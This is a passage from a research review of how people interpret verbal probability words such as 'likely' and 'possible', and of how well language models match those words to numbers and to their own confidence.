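The halving rule still works here with "highly" in place of "very". It predicts 86.3 for "highly likely" and 9.5 for "highly unlikely", close to the actual means of 85.3 and 9.2. "Likely" is within a few points of its value in the older studies.

The respondents were volunteers, mostly from Britain and the United States, and most were native English speakers. Differences between groups were small. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski estimates that Americans give numbers about 1.03 times as high as British respondents for the same phrase. More than half of the answers were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in a five, so a difference as small as that between 72% and 75% means little.

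Translation is a bigger problem, although Mosteller and Youtz judged its effects to be mild. In *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely ?* (2022), speakers of English, French, German, Mandarin and Arabic gave 4,400 answers by drawing pictures that show a probability as a share of marked icons. They assigned lower probabilities to the French, German, Mandarin and Arabic counterparts of "likely" and "probable" than to the English words, in some cases below 50%. Only five expressions showed no significant difference between any of the languages. A lexicon based on English readers may therefore fail when translated.

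### Individual readers differ

A stable average is of limited use to a writer with one reader, because individual readings vary. The property manager in the earlier lease example checks any answer that seems to have less than a 70% chance of being right. At least a tenth of Kucharski's respondents read "likely" as 60% or lower, and at least half read it as 75% or higher. So if they used the manager's threshold, between a tenth and a half of them would check an answer marked "likely".

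Dhami and Wallsten found that participants also used extremely different sets of phrases for probabilities, but that phrases of equal rank had similar meanings. If one person's third-strongest phrase is "probable" and another's is "a good chance", the two phrases probably mean about the same. An official who reads many papers by one analyst can learn that analyst's ranking, but can't infer a stranger's ranking from a single sentence.

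Averages mislead most for the word "possible." Mosteller and Youtz singled it out because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Petridis and colleagues describe the answers as having two peaks, one near zero and one near 50%, with a mean of about 37%. Suppose three readers in ten take "possible" to mean only that an event can't be ruled out, and put it at 5%, while the other seven put it at 50%. The mean is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 50% = 36.5%. A model developer who defined "possible" as 37% in a lexicon would be off by at least 13 points for every one of these readers. The real answers are more scattered, and some readers go far above 50%.

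A single person's understanding of a probability word can also be vague. Dhami and Mandel report that for some physicians, "possible" covers a range of 63 percentage points. More precise instructions to writers can't fix this, because the reader has no precise meaning for the writer to match.

Adding an adjective doesn't make a phrase much clearer. "Realistic possibility" has the widest spread of any phrase in Kucharski's quiz. At least half the respondents put it at 60% or higher, well above the official British range of 40–50%. Almost everybody reads "about even" as 50%, although it could cover most of the same range.

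### What shifts a reading

The same reader may give one word different numbers in different sentences.

People assign different numbers to the same probability word partly because events differ in their base rate, meaning how often they happen in general. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox showed in 1986 that people read the same expression as a higher probability for a common event than for a rare one. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues add in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) that weather forecasters' interpretations varied just as much with context, even though forecasters learn to associate particular phrases with particular numbers.

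Listeners can reasonably use a base rate to interpret a vague statement, but the speaker may already have taken it into account. A forecaster who says rain is "likely" in a dry month presumably knows the month is dry, so a listener who interprets "likely" as a lower probability for that reason counts the same fact twice.

People also tend to read a probability word as a higher number when the event is more severe. Ulmer and colleagues recount a study by Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) in which participants took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions are equally common. Other experiments that held base rates constant found the same pattern.

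One explanation is that listeners think the speaker is hedging out of tact. A doctor who thinks a patient will probably go deaf may say it is "possible" in order to break the news gently, and the patient corrects for this by taking the word to mean a higher number. Speakers do soften bad news in this way. Dhami and Mandel describe an experiment in which participants told a friend about a 50% chance that the friend's shares would fall. Participants who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to use phrases such as "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform tended towards "evenly probable".

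Listeners do not always correct for tact, though. When two people talk, this kind of softening could lead the listener to judge severe events *less* probable than mild ones. Correcting for tact helps only if the speaker was being polite, which listeners can't tell from the words alone.

One effect of negative wording is that people tend to place a negative phrase nearer to 0% than they place its positive counterpart to 100%. Lichtenstein and Newman's participants put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%. Reagan and colleagues found that, apart from expressions with the word "chance", positive expressions were generally closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. An overseer who assumes that "unlikely" is as far below 50% as "likely" is above it will therefore give it a higher number than people ordinarily do.

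Readers may also agree less about negative words. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was 20.7 points for "unlikely" and 13.0 for "likely". Kucharski's respondents, who saw the phrases on their own rather than in sentences, showed hardly any such difference (11.3 and 10.3). Some of the extra spread may come from misreadings. Kucharski mentions people mistaking "highly unlikely" for "highly likely", and a few answers at the wrong end of the scale are enough to inflate a standard deviation.

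The second effect is on decisions, and it occurs even when readers give two phrases the same probability. In an experiment by Teigen and Brun (1999), participants read either that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of working or that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group gave the two descriptions the same numerical probability, but Wintle and colleagues report that almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when they read the positive description. Positive phrases draw attention to reasons why an event might happen, and negative phrases to reasons why it might not. Researchers call this property *directionality*, and asking readers for a number doesn't measure it.

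### Several probability words in one statement

People often use more than one probability word in a statement. Budescu and Wallsten reported in 1995 that listeners tend to average such words into a single probability. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, use this finding to score text. They assembled a lookup table of 115 expressions from earlier studies, with an average of 336 human ratings per expression, and they score a text by averaging the values of its expressions. If one word stands for 40% and another for 73%, the text gets about 56%.

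The averaging rule also fits Kent's view that "we believe it likely that" means no more than "likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, their average is also 75%.

According to Dhami and Mandel, people who combine two verbal forecasts tend to "count" them, treating each "likely" as more evidence for the event, and end up with a more extreme estimate. When the same forecasts are given as numbers, people tend to average them. Counting makes sense if the forecasters have independent evidence, but not if they both read the same report, because the second forecast then adds no information.

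Neither rule clearly applies to a long answer in which one sentence uses "likely", another uses "may", and a third has no hedge. The words may also refer to different claims, and then an average of their probabilities doesn't describe any of those claims.

Lookup tables for converting probability words into numbers can differ even at the ends of the scale. Duan and colleagues' table puts "impossible" at 0% and "definite" at 99%, while Vogel and colleagues' averages are 7% and 95%. Researchers who use different tables will therefore get different values for the confidence expressed in the same text.

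### Four ways to show readers the official scale

Wintle and colleagues tested whether readers would follow the ranges in Directive 203 if they could see them. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them from Australia, and assigned them at random to four formats. Everyone read the same eight sentences from American intelligence reports, including a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely continue to deteriorate". "Very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" each appeared in two sentences.

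The control group saw only the words. A second group could click a link to a table of the official ranges. A third group saw the range in a tooltip when they moved the mouse over the word. The fourth group saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". After each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind.

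The main measure was how far a participant's range overlapped with the official one. If $L_1$ and $U_1$ are the ends of the participant's range and $L_2$ and $U_2$ the ends of the official range, then

$$\text{overlap} = 100 \times \frac{\min(U_1, U_2) - \max(L_1, L_2)}{\max(U_1, U_2) - \min(L_1, L_2)}$$

Suppose a reader thinks "likely" means 65–85%. The official range is 55–80%. The two ranges share 15 of the 30 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap is 50%. Ranges that don't touch get a negative score.

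| Format | Average overlap with official range | Best estimates inside official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Brackets worked far better than anything else for all four phrases. The link and the tooltip made little difference, partly because many people ignored them. Only 47% of the link group opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two sentences out of eight. In the tooltip group, 46% reported using the feature, for four or five sentences on average. Among people who used the aids at least once, the overlap rose to 44% for the table and 49% for the tooltip. That is still well short of 66%, although these people did not use the aids for every sentence.

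In the control group, which had no help, 59% of readers' best estimates were inside the official range. The overlap between readers' ranges and the official one was only 32%, because overlap is also lower when a reader's range is much wider or narrower. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to check an answer, the best estimate is probably the more relevant measure.

Readers in the bracket group had the writer's definition in front of them and only had to repeat it, but 18% of their best estimates were outside it. People who were better with numbers followed the official ranges more closely, with a correlation of 0.25 across the three groups that had access to those ranges.

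Ordinary readers take "likely" and "unlikely" to be more extreme than the directive's definitions. Across the experiment, the mean best estimate was 73% for "likely" and 29% for "unlikely", while the midpoints of the official ranges are 67.5% and 32.5%. When 809 participants later gave numbers for the words without any sentence, the means were 75% and 22%. At the ends of the scale, readers erred in the other direction, reading "almost no chance" as higher and "almost certainly" as lower than the official ranges.

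### The climate panel's scale

Wintle and colleagues summarise similar, earlier experiments by David Budescu and colleagues, which used sentences from IPCC reports on climate change. In an international study from 2014, readings were consistent with the IPCC's scale 27% of the time when participants had a link to it and 40% when they saw the numbers in brackets. In an online survey by the same researchers, participants clicked on the link only about one time in eight, so providing a link is close to providing no numbers.

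A nationally representative survey that Budescu and colleagues published in 2012 included a group that saw no numbers. On average, 21% of that group's best estimates fell within the official ranges, compared with 19% for the group given a link to the ranges and 30% for the group that saw them in brackets. The mean reading of "likely" was 54% and that of "unlikely" was 44%. The panel's range for "likely" starts at 66% and its range for "unlikely" ends at 33%, so readers interpreted both words as much closer to 50% than the panel intended.

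Putting the numbers in the text helped in all three studies. Far fewer readers agreed with the climate panel than with the intelligence directive, but the width of the ranges doesn't explain the difference. For the four phrases, the panel's ranges add up to 87 percentage points and the directive's to 80.

The way the panel states its ranges may partly explain why people's readings move towards the middle. The panel defines "likely" as anything above 66%, but Wintle and colleagues point out that a reader might reasonably expect it to stop at 90%, where "very likely" begins. Harris and colleagues found that readings moved less towards the middle when the scale gave both ends of a range, such as 66–100%, instead of only "above 66%".

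The subject probably also matters. In Budescu's studies, readings were correlated with ideology and with beliefs about climate change. Someone who doubts that heatwaves will become more frequent can express that doubt by giving "very likely" a low number, even though the question is about what the authors meant. Wintle and colleagues found no correlation between political orientation and best estimates for their intelligence sentences. Their participants had also volunteered for a research project, whereas the 2012 survey was nationally representative. Because the studies differ in subject, scale and sample, they can't show how much each contributes.

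### Fitting the scale to readers, and adding numbers to words

If readers don't adopt an organisation's official meanings for probability words, the organisation could define the words as readers already understand them. Researchers build these definitions from readers' answers. In one method, they plot a curve for each word showing how often people give each number as its best value. They put the boundary between two neighbouring words where the curves cross, because a number there is equally likely to belong to either word.

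Ho and colleagues did this with a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts and concluded that the analysts' own meanings did not match the official ones. Wintle and colleagues found a closer match in their larger public sample. Dhami and Mandel note that lexicons of this kind improve agreement when researchers test them on new people, but that agreement is still far from complete. This is to be expected, because individual readings vary and a new boundary can suit the average reader without suiting every reader. A lexicon based on average readings may also have no word for a 99.5% chance, because average readings of "almost certain" are moderate.

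Combining a probability word with a numerical range has side effects. Readers may misunderstand the range. Some assume the middle is most likely, others treat all values in it as equally likely, and a few believe the upper or lower end is the correct value. A range can also delay a decision. In one study that Dhami and Mandel review, almost half the participants who saw a range waited for more information, even though waiting cost them and they already had a best estimate.

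A single number avoids some of this, but a word next to it still affects how people respond. After a wrong forecast, people trusted a forecaster less if the forecast had read "unlikely, 20%" than if the number had come first. The European Medicines Agency recommends pairing words such as "common" with figures to describe how often a drug causes side effects. Patients who saw such pairs gave higher estimates of the likelihood of side effects from a cancer treatment than those who saw precise numbers alone, and they weren't more satisfied with the information.

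From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit tried putting numbers next to probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Alan Barnes, who promoted the practice there, reported that analysts resisted at first, then got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their estimates.

### Why people write words and want numbers

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, and most prefer to receive it in numbers. Dhami and Mandel call this a "preference paradox".

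Speakers find words easier to use than numbers. They can rarely work out an exact probability, and words avoid false precision. Words also have social uses, as the shares experiment showed. Some people who wrote the climate panel's reports have admitted choosing terms partly to suit policymakers, who wanted something they could act on.

Wording can protect a speaker's reputation. When an improbable event happens, a forecaster who gave it "a small chance" loses less credibility than one who called it "doubtful". But vague language isn't always safer than a number, since a forecaster who said "unlikely" loses more credibility than one who said "20%".

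People rate numbers as clearer than words, and policymakers have asked for single values instead of ranges. Readers usually have a decision to make, and a number is easier to compare with a threshold, combine with other estimates and check against the outcome later.

Speakers become more willing to use numbers as the stakes rise. For example, physicians' preference for words over figures such as "1 in 50" weakens when a side effect is severe. Ulmer and colleagues' claim that speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis tend to prefer numbers is too broad, because Dhami and Mandel cite studies of both professions in which speakers preferred words.

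People who are less numerate have more trouble with probability words as well as numbers. They distinguish less well between different terms, and their interpretations change more with the subject. The evidence therefore gives little support for avoiding numbers to help these readers, as some speakers do.

Dhami and Mandel conclude that speakers should give precise numbers when the consequences are serious, or a numerical range when they can't honestly be precise. They accept that words are good enough, and may even be ideal, for most everyday conversation. Their case for clear communication is strong, but it depends on the speaker having an estimate worth communicating, and stating a bad estimate clearly may do more harm than stating it vaguely.

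### Human speakers and single sentences

In nearly all of these experiments, the speaker is a person, such as a doctor, friend or analyst, or participants see a list of phrases with no speaker. The speaker's identity matters most when readers allow for politeness. Patients adjust how they interpret a doctor's "possible" because the doctor may be trying to spare their feelings or protect a reputation. A chatbot's reader might see no such motive and take the word at face value, or might discount it because chatbots tend to be polite. Dhami and Mandel list the growing use of AI as a source of probabilities among the open research questions.

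The statements are also typically one sentence with one probability word, while a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs, with reasons and examples that affect how convincing it seems. And the experimenters ask for a number, which an ordinary reader may never form. The property manager, for example, could read "likely" and skip the check without estimating a probability.

Most of the sentences in these studies are about events in the world, such as a war or a side effect. When a model writes that a tenant can "likely" leave early, the lease already determines whether that is true, so "likely" describes the chance that the model's answer is right. The relevant base rate is then how often the model answers such questions correctly, and readers who think it is usually right may read "likely" as a higher number than readers who don't.

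## How models match probability words to numbers

Researchers can give language models the same standard test psychologists give people, showing them a probability word and asking for a number. They have also run the test in reverse, giving a model a probability and asking it to pick the word.

### Eleven words and 19 models

Petridis and colleagues ran the broadest test, on models ranging from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model each of eleven words ten times and required a whole number from 0 (the event will definitely not happen) to 100 (it definitely will) in reply. The prompt defined both ends of the scale because some models had reversed the scale in early trials.

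The models' average numbers for the words followed the same order as people's. The averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly matched the human ones. "Possible" was furthest off, averaging about 51 for the models and 37 for people. But people's readings of "possible" split between near zero and near 50, so a model's answer of 51 matches only the group near 50.

For the other words, most models gave somewhat higher numbers than people do. The shift shows up in the sum of the values for two opposite words, which would be 100 if the values were equally far above and below 50.

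| Pair | Models' total | People's total | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| impossible + certain | 99.9 | 98 | 1.2 |
| very unlikely + very likely | 95.7 | 93 | 2.9 |
| improbable + probable | 91.3 | 84 | 6.9 |
| unlikely + likely | 95.7 | 85 | 5.4 |

The upward shift in the models' numbers brings their totals closer to 100 than people's, so the closer totals aren't evidence of better logic. The models' numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 10.7 points more than people's, or about five points per word.

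The five-point difference is no larger than the difference between one human study and another. The numbers people gave for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 92 in Kucharski's online quiz, and to 97 among Wintle and colleagues' participants who rated the words without a sentence. The models' total of 95.7 falls between the two. Petridis and colleagues compared the models with Mosteller and Youtz's averages, which date from 1990 and earlier. They acknowledge that human readings may have changed since then, so the benchmark's age may partly explain the upward shift.

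On average, the shift was 2.1 points larger for negative words, but the result was on the edge of statistical significance, and they call it only suggestive.

A second version of the prompt asked for a short explanation with each number. Most models gave steadier answers, but the models differed more from one another and the upward shift remained. Explanations also introduced new mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, put "impossible" near zero in some trials, at 50 in others, and at 90 in at least one, where it had reversed the scale. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a 1 because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the text of the prompt. Several larger models became less steady only on "possible", perhaps because their explanations used one of the word's two meanings in some trials and the other in the rest.

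### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converted consistently between numbers and words. They gave the model a number between 0 and 100 and asked for a matching word or short phrase. In a separate query, they gave it that phrase and asked for a number. If a model converts 43 to "roughly even" and then "roughly even" to 50, the error is 7. They ran 150 of these paired queries on each model.

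Two reference points help in judging the average error. A model that ignored its input and always came back with 50 would be off by 25 points on average. At the other extreme, even a perfectly consistent model makes some error if it uses only a few values. Suppose it has $k$ of them, spread evenly over the scale. Each value then covers a stretch of width $100/k$, and a random number in that stretch is on average a quarter of the width from the middle:

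$$\text{smallest possible error} = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

GPT-5.5 gave 15 different values, so its error was unlikely to fall much below 1.7 points. Its actual error was 4.5, the lowest of the 19. Claude Opus 4.5's error was 6.6 and GPT-4o's was 7.1.

Four models (GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B) had errors between 26 and 28, which is worse than always answering 50. Mistral-7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from random pairings of its inputs and outputs. Larger models seem to do better than smaller ones in the same family. The error was 4.6 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano, and the larger of two Gemma4 models had an error of 7.6, compared with 20.7 for the smaller. The smaller Gemma4 was also inconsistent, giving about three different phrases in five attempts at the same number.

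A low error means that the model's two mappings are consistent with each other, but they may not match anyone else's. A model that used "unlikely" for 80% in both directions would still have a very low error.

### Words inside sentences

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, put 17 expressions into short sentences, whereas Petridis and colleagues presented each word on its own. A typical prompt gave the statement "They will probably launch before us" and asked the model how probable it thought the launch was. They compared the models' answers with an existing survey of 123 people recruited through social media, who they concede may not represent the wider public. The study was later published in *npj Complexity*.

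In the 2024 version, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "little chance" and "we doubt". The two medians were identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

A count of significant differences can make the gaps sound bigger than they are, because it includes small ones. GPT-3.5's median for "probable", for example, was only 5 points from the human median. The size of a gap also depends on which people are sampled. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), an article for a general audience, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a reader takes it to mean 65%. The median for "likely" among Kucharski's 5,174 respondents was 75%, so the gap between them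 and that model would be 5 points rather than 15.

Tang and colleagues also tested sentences about "he" or "she", such as "She probably takes the bus to work". The GPT models' answers varied less than people's, and for some expressions every answer was the same. Kejriwal writes that changing "he" to "she" often made the estimates more rigid, but in the 2024 results the answers bunched together for both pronouns, with almost no difference between them. GPT-3.5's answers for "almost no chance" and "little chance" differed by 4 or 5 points between the "he" sentences and the neutral ones. But the neutral sentences were about things like concerts and museums, while the "he" and "she" sentences were about personal habits, so the pronoun may not be the cause.

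Changing the language had larger effects. When Tang and colleagues translated the sentences into Chinese, both GPT models' medians for "highly likely" moved by 10 points. For "we doubt", the median moved by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. ERNIE-4, which the Chinese company Baidu trained mostly on Chinese text, was also 40 points from the human median on that phrase. Such large gaps on one phrase in all three models look like a translation problem. The study also had no Chinese-speaking participants, so it can't show whether the models misinterpreted the Chinese phrases. People give different numbers for "likely" and its Mandarin counterpart, and a model that did the same would be interpreting them correctly.

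### When the model has its own opinion

Tang and colleagues asked the model for its own prediction, so its prior beliefs about the event could affect the answer. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) instead asked how sure a named speaker was. They began with statements that nobody could check, like "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". Ninety-four people answered in steps of five points, and ten models then did the same task.

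Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number. Always choosing the most popular number for each expression would score 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, while GPT-4 scored 24.4% and Google's Gemini 25.4%. Seven of the ten models were closer to the typical reading than individual people were.

This result shows an impressive knowledge of vocabulary, but it is less reassuring about communication. Readers interpret probability words so differently that even the best possible guess matches a randomly chosen reader's interpretation only about a quarter of the time.

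Belem and colleagues then tested trivia statements that were clearly true or false. They still asked how sure the speaker was, so the truth of the statement should have made no difference. Yet six of the best models gave numbers averaging 7.0 points lower when the statement was false, and for "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People were affected much less. Their agreement with the typical reading was 0.9 percentage points lower than for the uncheckable statements, while the models' agreement was 4.3 points lower on average. In another test, with 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models again gave lower numbers for false statements, by 6 to 17 points.

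The same thing can happen in ordinary writing tasks. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". The headline about human activity as the main driver of climate change said that scientists "conclude" this. The headline about early vaccination and autism said that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline is arguably better journalism, but an overseer who relies on a model to summarise an expert's report would get a mix of the expert's uncertainty and the model's. Petridis and colleagues' results don't show whether newer models still do this, because their prompts contained no statement that a model could rate as true or false.

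Medical questions also vary in severity and emotional tone. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) had four chatbots interpret ten words for medical risk and compared their answers with human averages from a pooled analysis of earlier health studies. For mild conditions and calmly worded questions, the chatbots averaged 69% for "likely" and 70% for "probable", close to the human means of 72% and 70%. For "possible", the chatbots averaged 30% and people 43%, a gap in the opposite direction from the one Petridis and colleagues found. The four chatbots ranged from 14% to 56% on that word, so the average depends heavily on which models a study includes.

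Making the condition more severe or the question more anxious significantly changed the number given for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word. People's readings also change with severity, so some of this variation is human-like. Jackson and colleagues got these numbers only by instructing the chatbots to give one. Without that instruction, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave no number in about 93% of replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 31%. The chatbots omitted the number more often when the condition was severe or the patient sounded anxious, which is when a patient may most want to know what "rare" means.

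### Choosing words for known probabilities

When a model answers a question, it has to choose probability words rather than interpret them. Tang and colleagues tested this with a small exercise for GPT-4. In one example, the model saw the heights of 20 specimens and had to choose among five phrases, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", to describe the chance that the next one would measure below 99. Twelve of the 20 were below 99, so the chance was roughly 60%. GPT-4 beat random guessing on all four of the study's consistency measures. But it scored nearly perfectly on one by giving the same answer throughout a series of questions, and its score dropped steeply on a stricter version that gave no credit for this.

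Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on a larger scale. They imagined a forecasting program that produces 100 estimates of the probability of an event such as a flood (0.08, 0.06, 0.12 and so on). Each model described the forecast by picking one of seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven certainty terms, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

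The estimates came from a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its peak, the mode, sets how likely the event is, and a second number sets how tightly the estimates cluster around the peak. Combining ten modes from 0.05 to 0.95 with ten levels of clustering gave 100 forecasts. Each model described every forecast ten times, in six settings that ranged from cancer to restaurant tips and at ten temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

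The *consistency* score is the share of matching pairs among the ten descriptions of one forecast. If a model writes "likely" eight times and "very likely" twice, 29 of the 45 pairs match, for a score of 0.64.

Their *calibration* score has little to do with calibration in the usual sense. It compares forecasts that received different words and checks whether the stronger word went with the higher mode. A pair in the right order counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a pair in the wrong order 0. The total, $J$, is divided by its maximum, and a penalty applies to models that leave words unused:

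$$\text{calibration score} = \frac{J}{J_{\max}} \times \frac{\log w}{\log 7}$$

where $w$ is the number of different words the model used. The score therefore measures rank order and breadth of vocabulary. A model could call a 55% chance "very likely" and still score 1, provided it used all seven words and kept them in order. A model that used only three words would score at most 0.56, even if it never put two forecasts in the wrong order.

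| Model | Likelihood: calibration | Likelihood: consistency | Certainty: calibration | Certainty: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
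| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

High consistency means little without calibration. A model that wrote "likely" for everything would score 1 on consistency and 0 on calibration, and DeepSeek R1-7B's likelihood scores are fairly close to this. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.4 uses one fixed likelihood word for each mode.

Rank order doesn't show whether the words are the right strength, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the models' choices with probability ranges from experts and the IPCC. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and most of the others by 24 to 41. All nine models tended to choose words that were too strong.

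### Why precomputed statistics didn't help

To test whether the weaker models had just struggled to summarise a list of 100 numbers, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues put the mode and the clustering value directly into the prompt. No model improved, and several small ones got slightly worse. The researchers conclude that the weaker models have difficulty turning a known number into a word.

This is convincing for likelihood. The estimates in each list were close to one value, so working out the probability wasn't the hard part. The prompt also didn't define the words. A model told that the mode is 0.65 still has to choose a word for it, and the official scales disagree about which word to use.

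The certainty results are harder to attribute to a failing in the models. At a mode of 0.55, the standard deviation of the estimates is about 7 percentage points in the loosest forecasts and 1.6 in the tightest. A sensible person might call all of these "somewhat certain", and the models mostly used "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". The prompt didn't indicate that a spread of 7 points was the most uncertain case in the experiment. Stating the clustering value, which ran from 50 to 950, doesn't help a model that lacks information about which values count as high. The scores also depend on how uncertainty is defined. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the variance of the distribution instead of the clustering value, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.33 to 0.54.

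### "Close to humans" and "miscalibrated"

Petridis and colleagues conclude that models track human readings closely, while Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that models are generally miscalibrated. The choice of models explains much of this conflict. Seven of the nine models in the second study are open, and six of those have eight billion parameters or fewer. Small models also did badly in Petridis and colleagues' round trip. The studies agree about the three models they both tested. GPT-5.4 had a round-trip error of 5 points and a likelihood score of 0.96, while Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had errors of about 27 points and scores of 0.51 and 0.42.

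The tasks differ too. Someone can recognise a word's meaning without being able to choose the right word from a list, and the same could be true of a model. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also had no human participants, so their results can't show how far the models' interpretations differ from those of ordinary readers. GPT-5.4's agreement with expert ranges is only partly reassuring, because members of the public often misread the climate panel's terms.

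The evidence mostly suggests that large commercial models match common likelihood words to numbers close to those humans choose. The exceptions are the word "possible" and statements that the model already tends to rate as true or false. Results for small open models are much worse, and people do use these models, often because they can run them on their own computers.

### A word's definition and its use

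None of these tests shows what probability "likely" stands for when a model uses it in an answer, because the researchers always supplied either the word or the probability. A model can say that "likely" means about 70% just from having learned how people talk about the word. For it to use "likely" that way about its own answers, its choice of words must also depend on its internal confidence, which learning the definition doesn't guarantee.

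Duan and colleagues tried to infer what confidence words mean from how models use them. They collected answers in which models had expressed their confidence in words, and fitted a value to each expression to best predict whether the answers were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "very likely" got a value of 0.36, whereas people's readings average 0.85. Jackson and colleagues had asked ChatGPT-4o what "very likely" meant in a medical context, and it answered 77% on average.

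The fitted values are rough. The value for "likely" was exactly zero, which, read as an accuracy rate, would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it used the word. Duan and colleagues note that values for rarely used words are unstable, and they fitted theirs on only 300 questions from each dataset. The values also reflect accuracy, so a low one could mean that the model was overconfident rather than that it used the word in an unusual sense. Still, the contrast shows how far a word's definition can be from how often the model is right when it uses the word, and Liu and Cohan found that models apply even their own confidence words inconsistently.

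This weakens a practical warning from Petridis and colleagues, who argue that a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" will underestimate the model's intended probability, because models assign "unlikely" a higher number than people do. Suppose the model defines the word as 20% and the patient reads it as 15%. The patient's estimate is 5 points too low if the model's internal confidence was 20% when it wrote "unlikely", but 25 points too low if it was 40%. In the second case, aligning the two definitions would remove only 5 of the 25 points.

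## Whether models' words track their own confidence

Readers can learn what "likely" means in a model's answers only if the model uses the word at about the same level of internal confidence each time. If it doesn't, a lexicon published by the developer would misdescribe the model's usage. Most tests of this consistency compare a model's internal confidence with the certainty people would read into its words. A newer kind of test measures only whether the model's own usage is consistent, without considering how people would read it.

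### Scoring the wording against repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised the procedure that most later studies follow. They treat an answer as a series of claims and measure the expressed confidence, or "decisiveness", of each one. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim after seeing only the answer. If an answer states flatly that Barack Obama is a politician from the United States and then says "I think" he was born in 1961, the first claim is more decisive than the second. A judge model, Gemini Ultra, scored each claim's decisiveness from 0 to 1.

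They estimated internal confidence by resampling, drawing 20 more answers and having the judge count how many contradicted the claim. The faithfulness of an answer with $N$ claims is then

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model writes that a lease runs until June and that the tenant can probably leave early. The first claim has a decisiveness of 1.00 and a confidence of 0.95, and the second has 0.70 and 0.60. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, which average 0.075, so faithfulness is 1 − 0.075 = 0.925. Hedging too much lowers the score as much as hedging too little.

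A plain average of $F$ would overrate confident models. A model that never hedges would score its average internal confidence, which could be 0.9 on easy questions. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted answers into ten bins by internal confidence and gave each bin equal weight. A model that never hedges scores 0.5 on this measure.

The study tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, although their answers often differed when a question was repeated. Their scores for how well their words matched their confidence ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When the prompt asked for hedges, the best scores rose to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra.

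Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for any wording unrelated to confidence, but it is only the score for wording that is always fully decisive. If a model gives every claim the same decisiveness $d$, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the score is

$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + d - d^2$$

For $d = 1$ this is 0.50. For $d = 0.7$, roughly the strength of "likely", it is 0.71. So a model that attached "likely" to every answer would have beaten the best result in the study without indicating which answers it was sure of. The relationship between decisiveness and confidence is better evidence, and Yona and colleagues found that it was weak even in the best cases. The models hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

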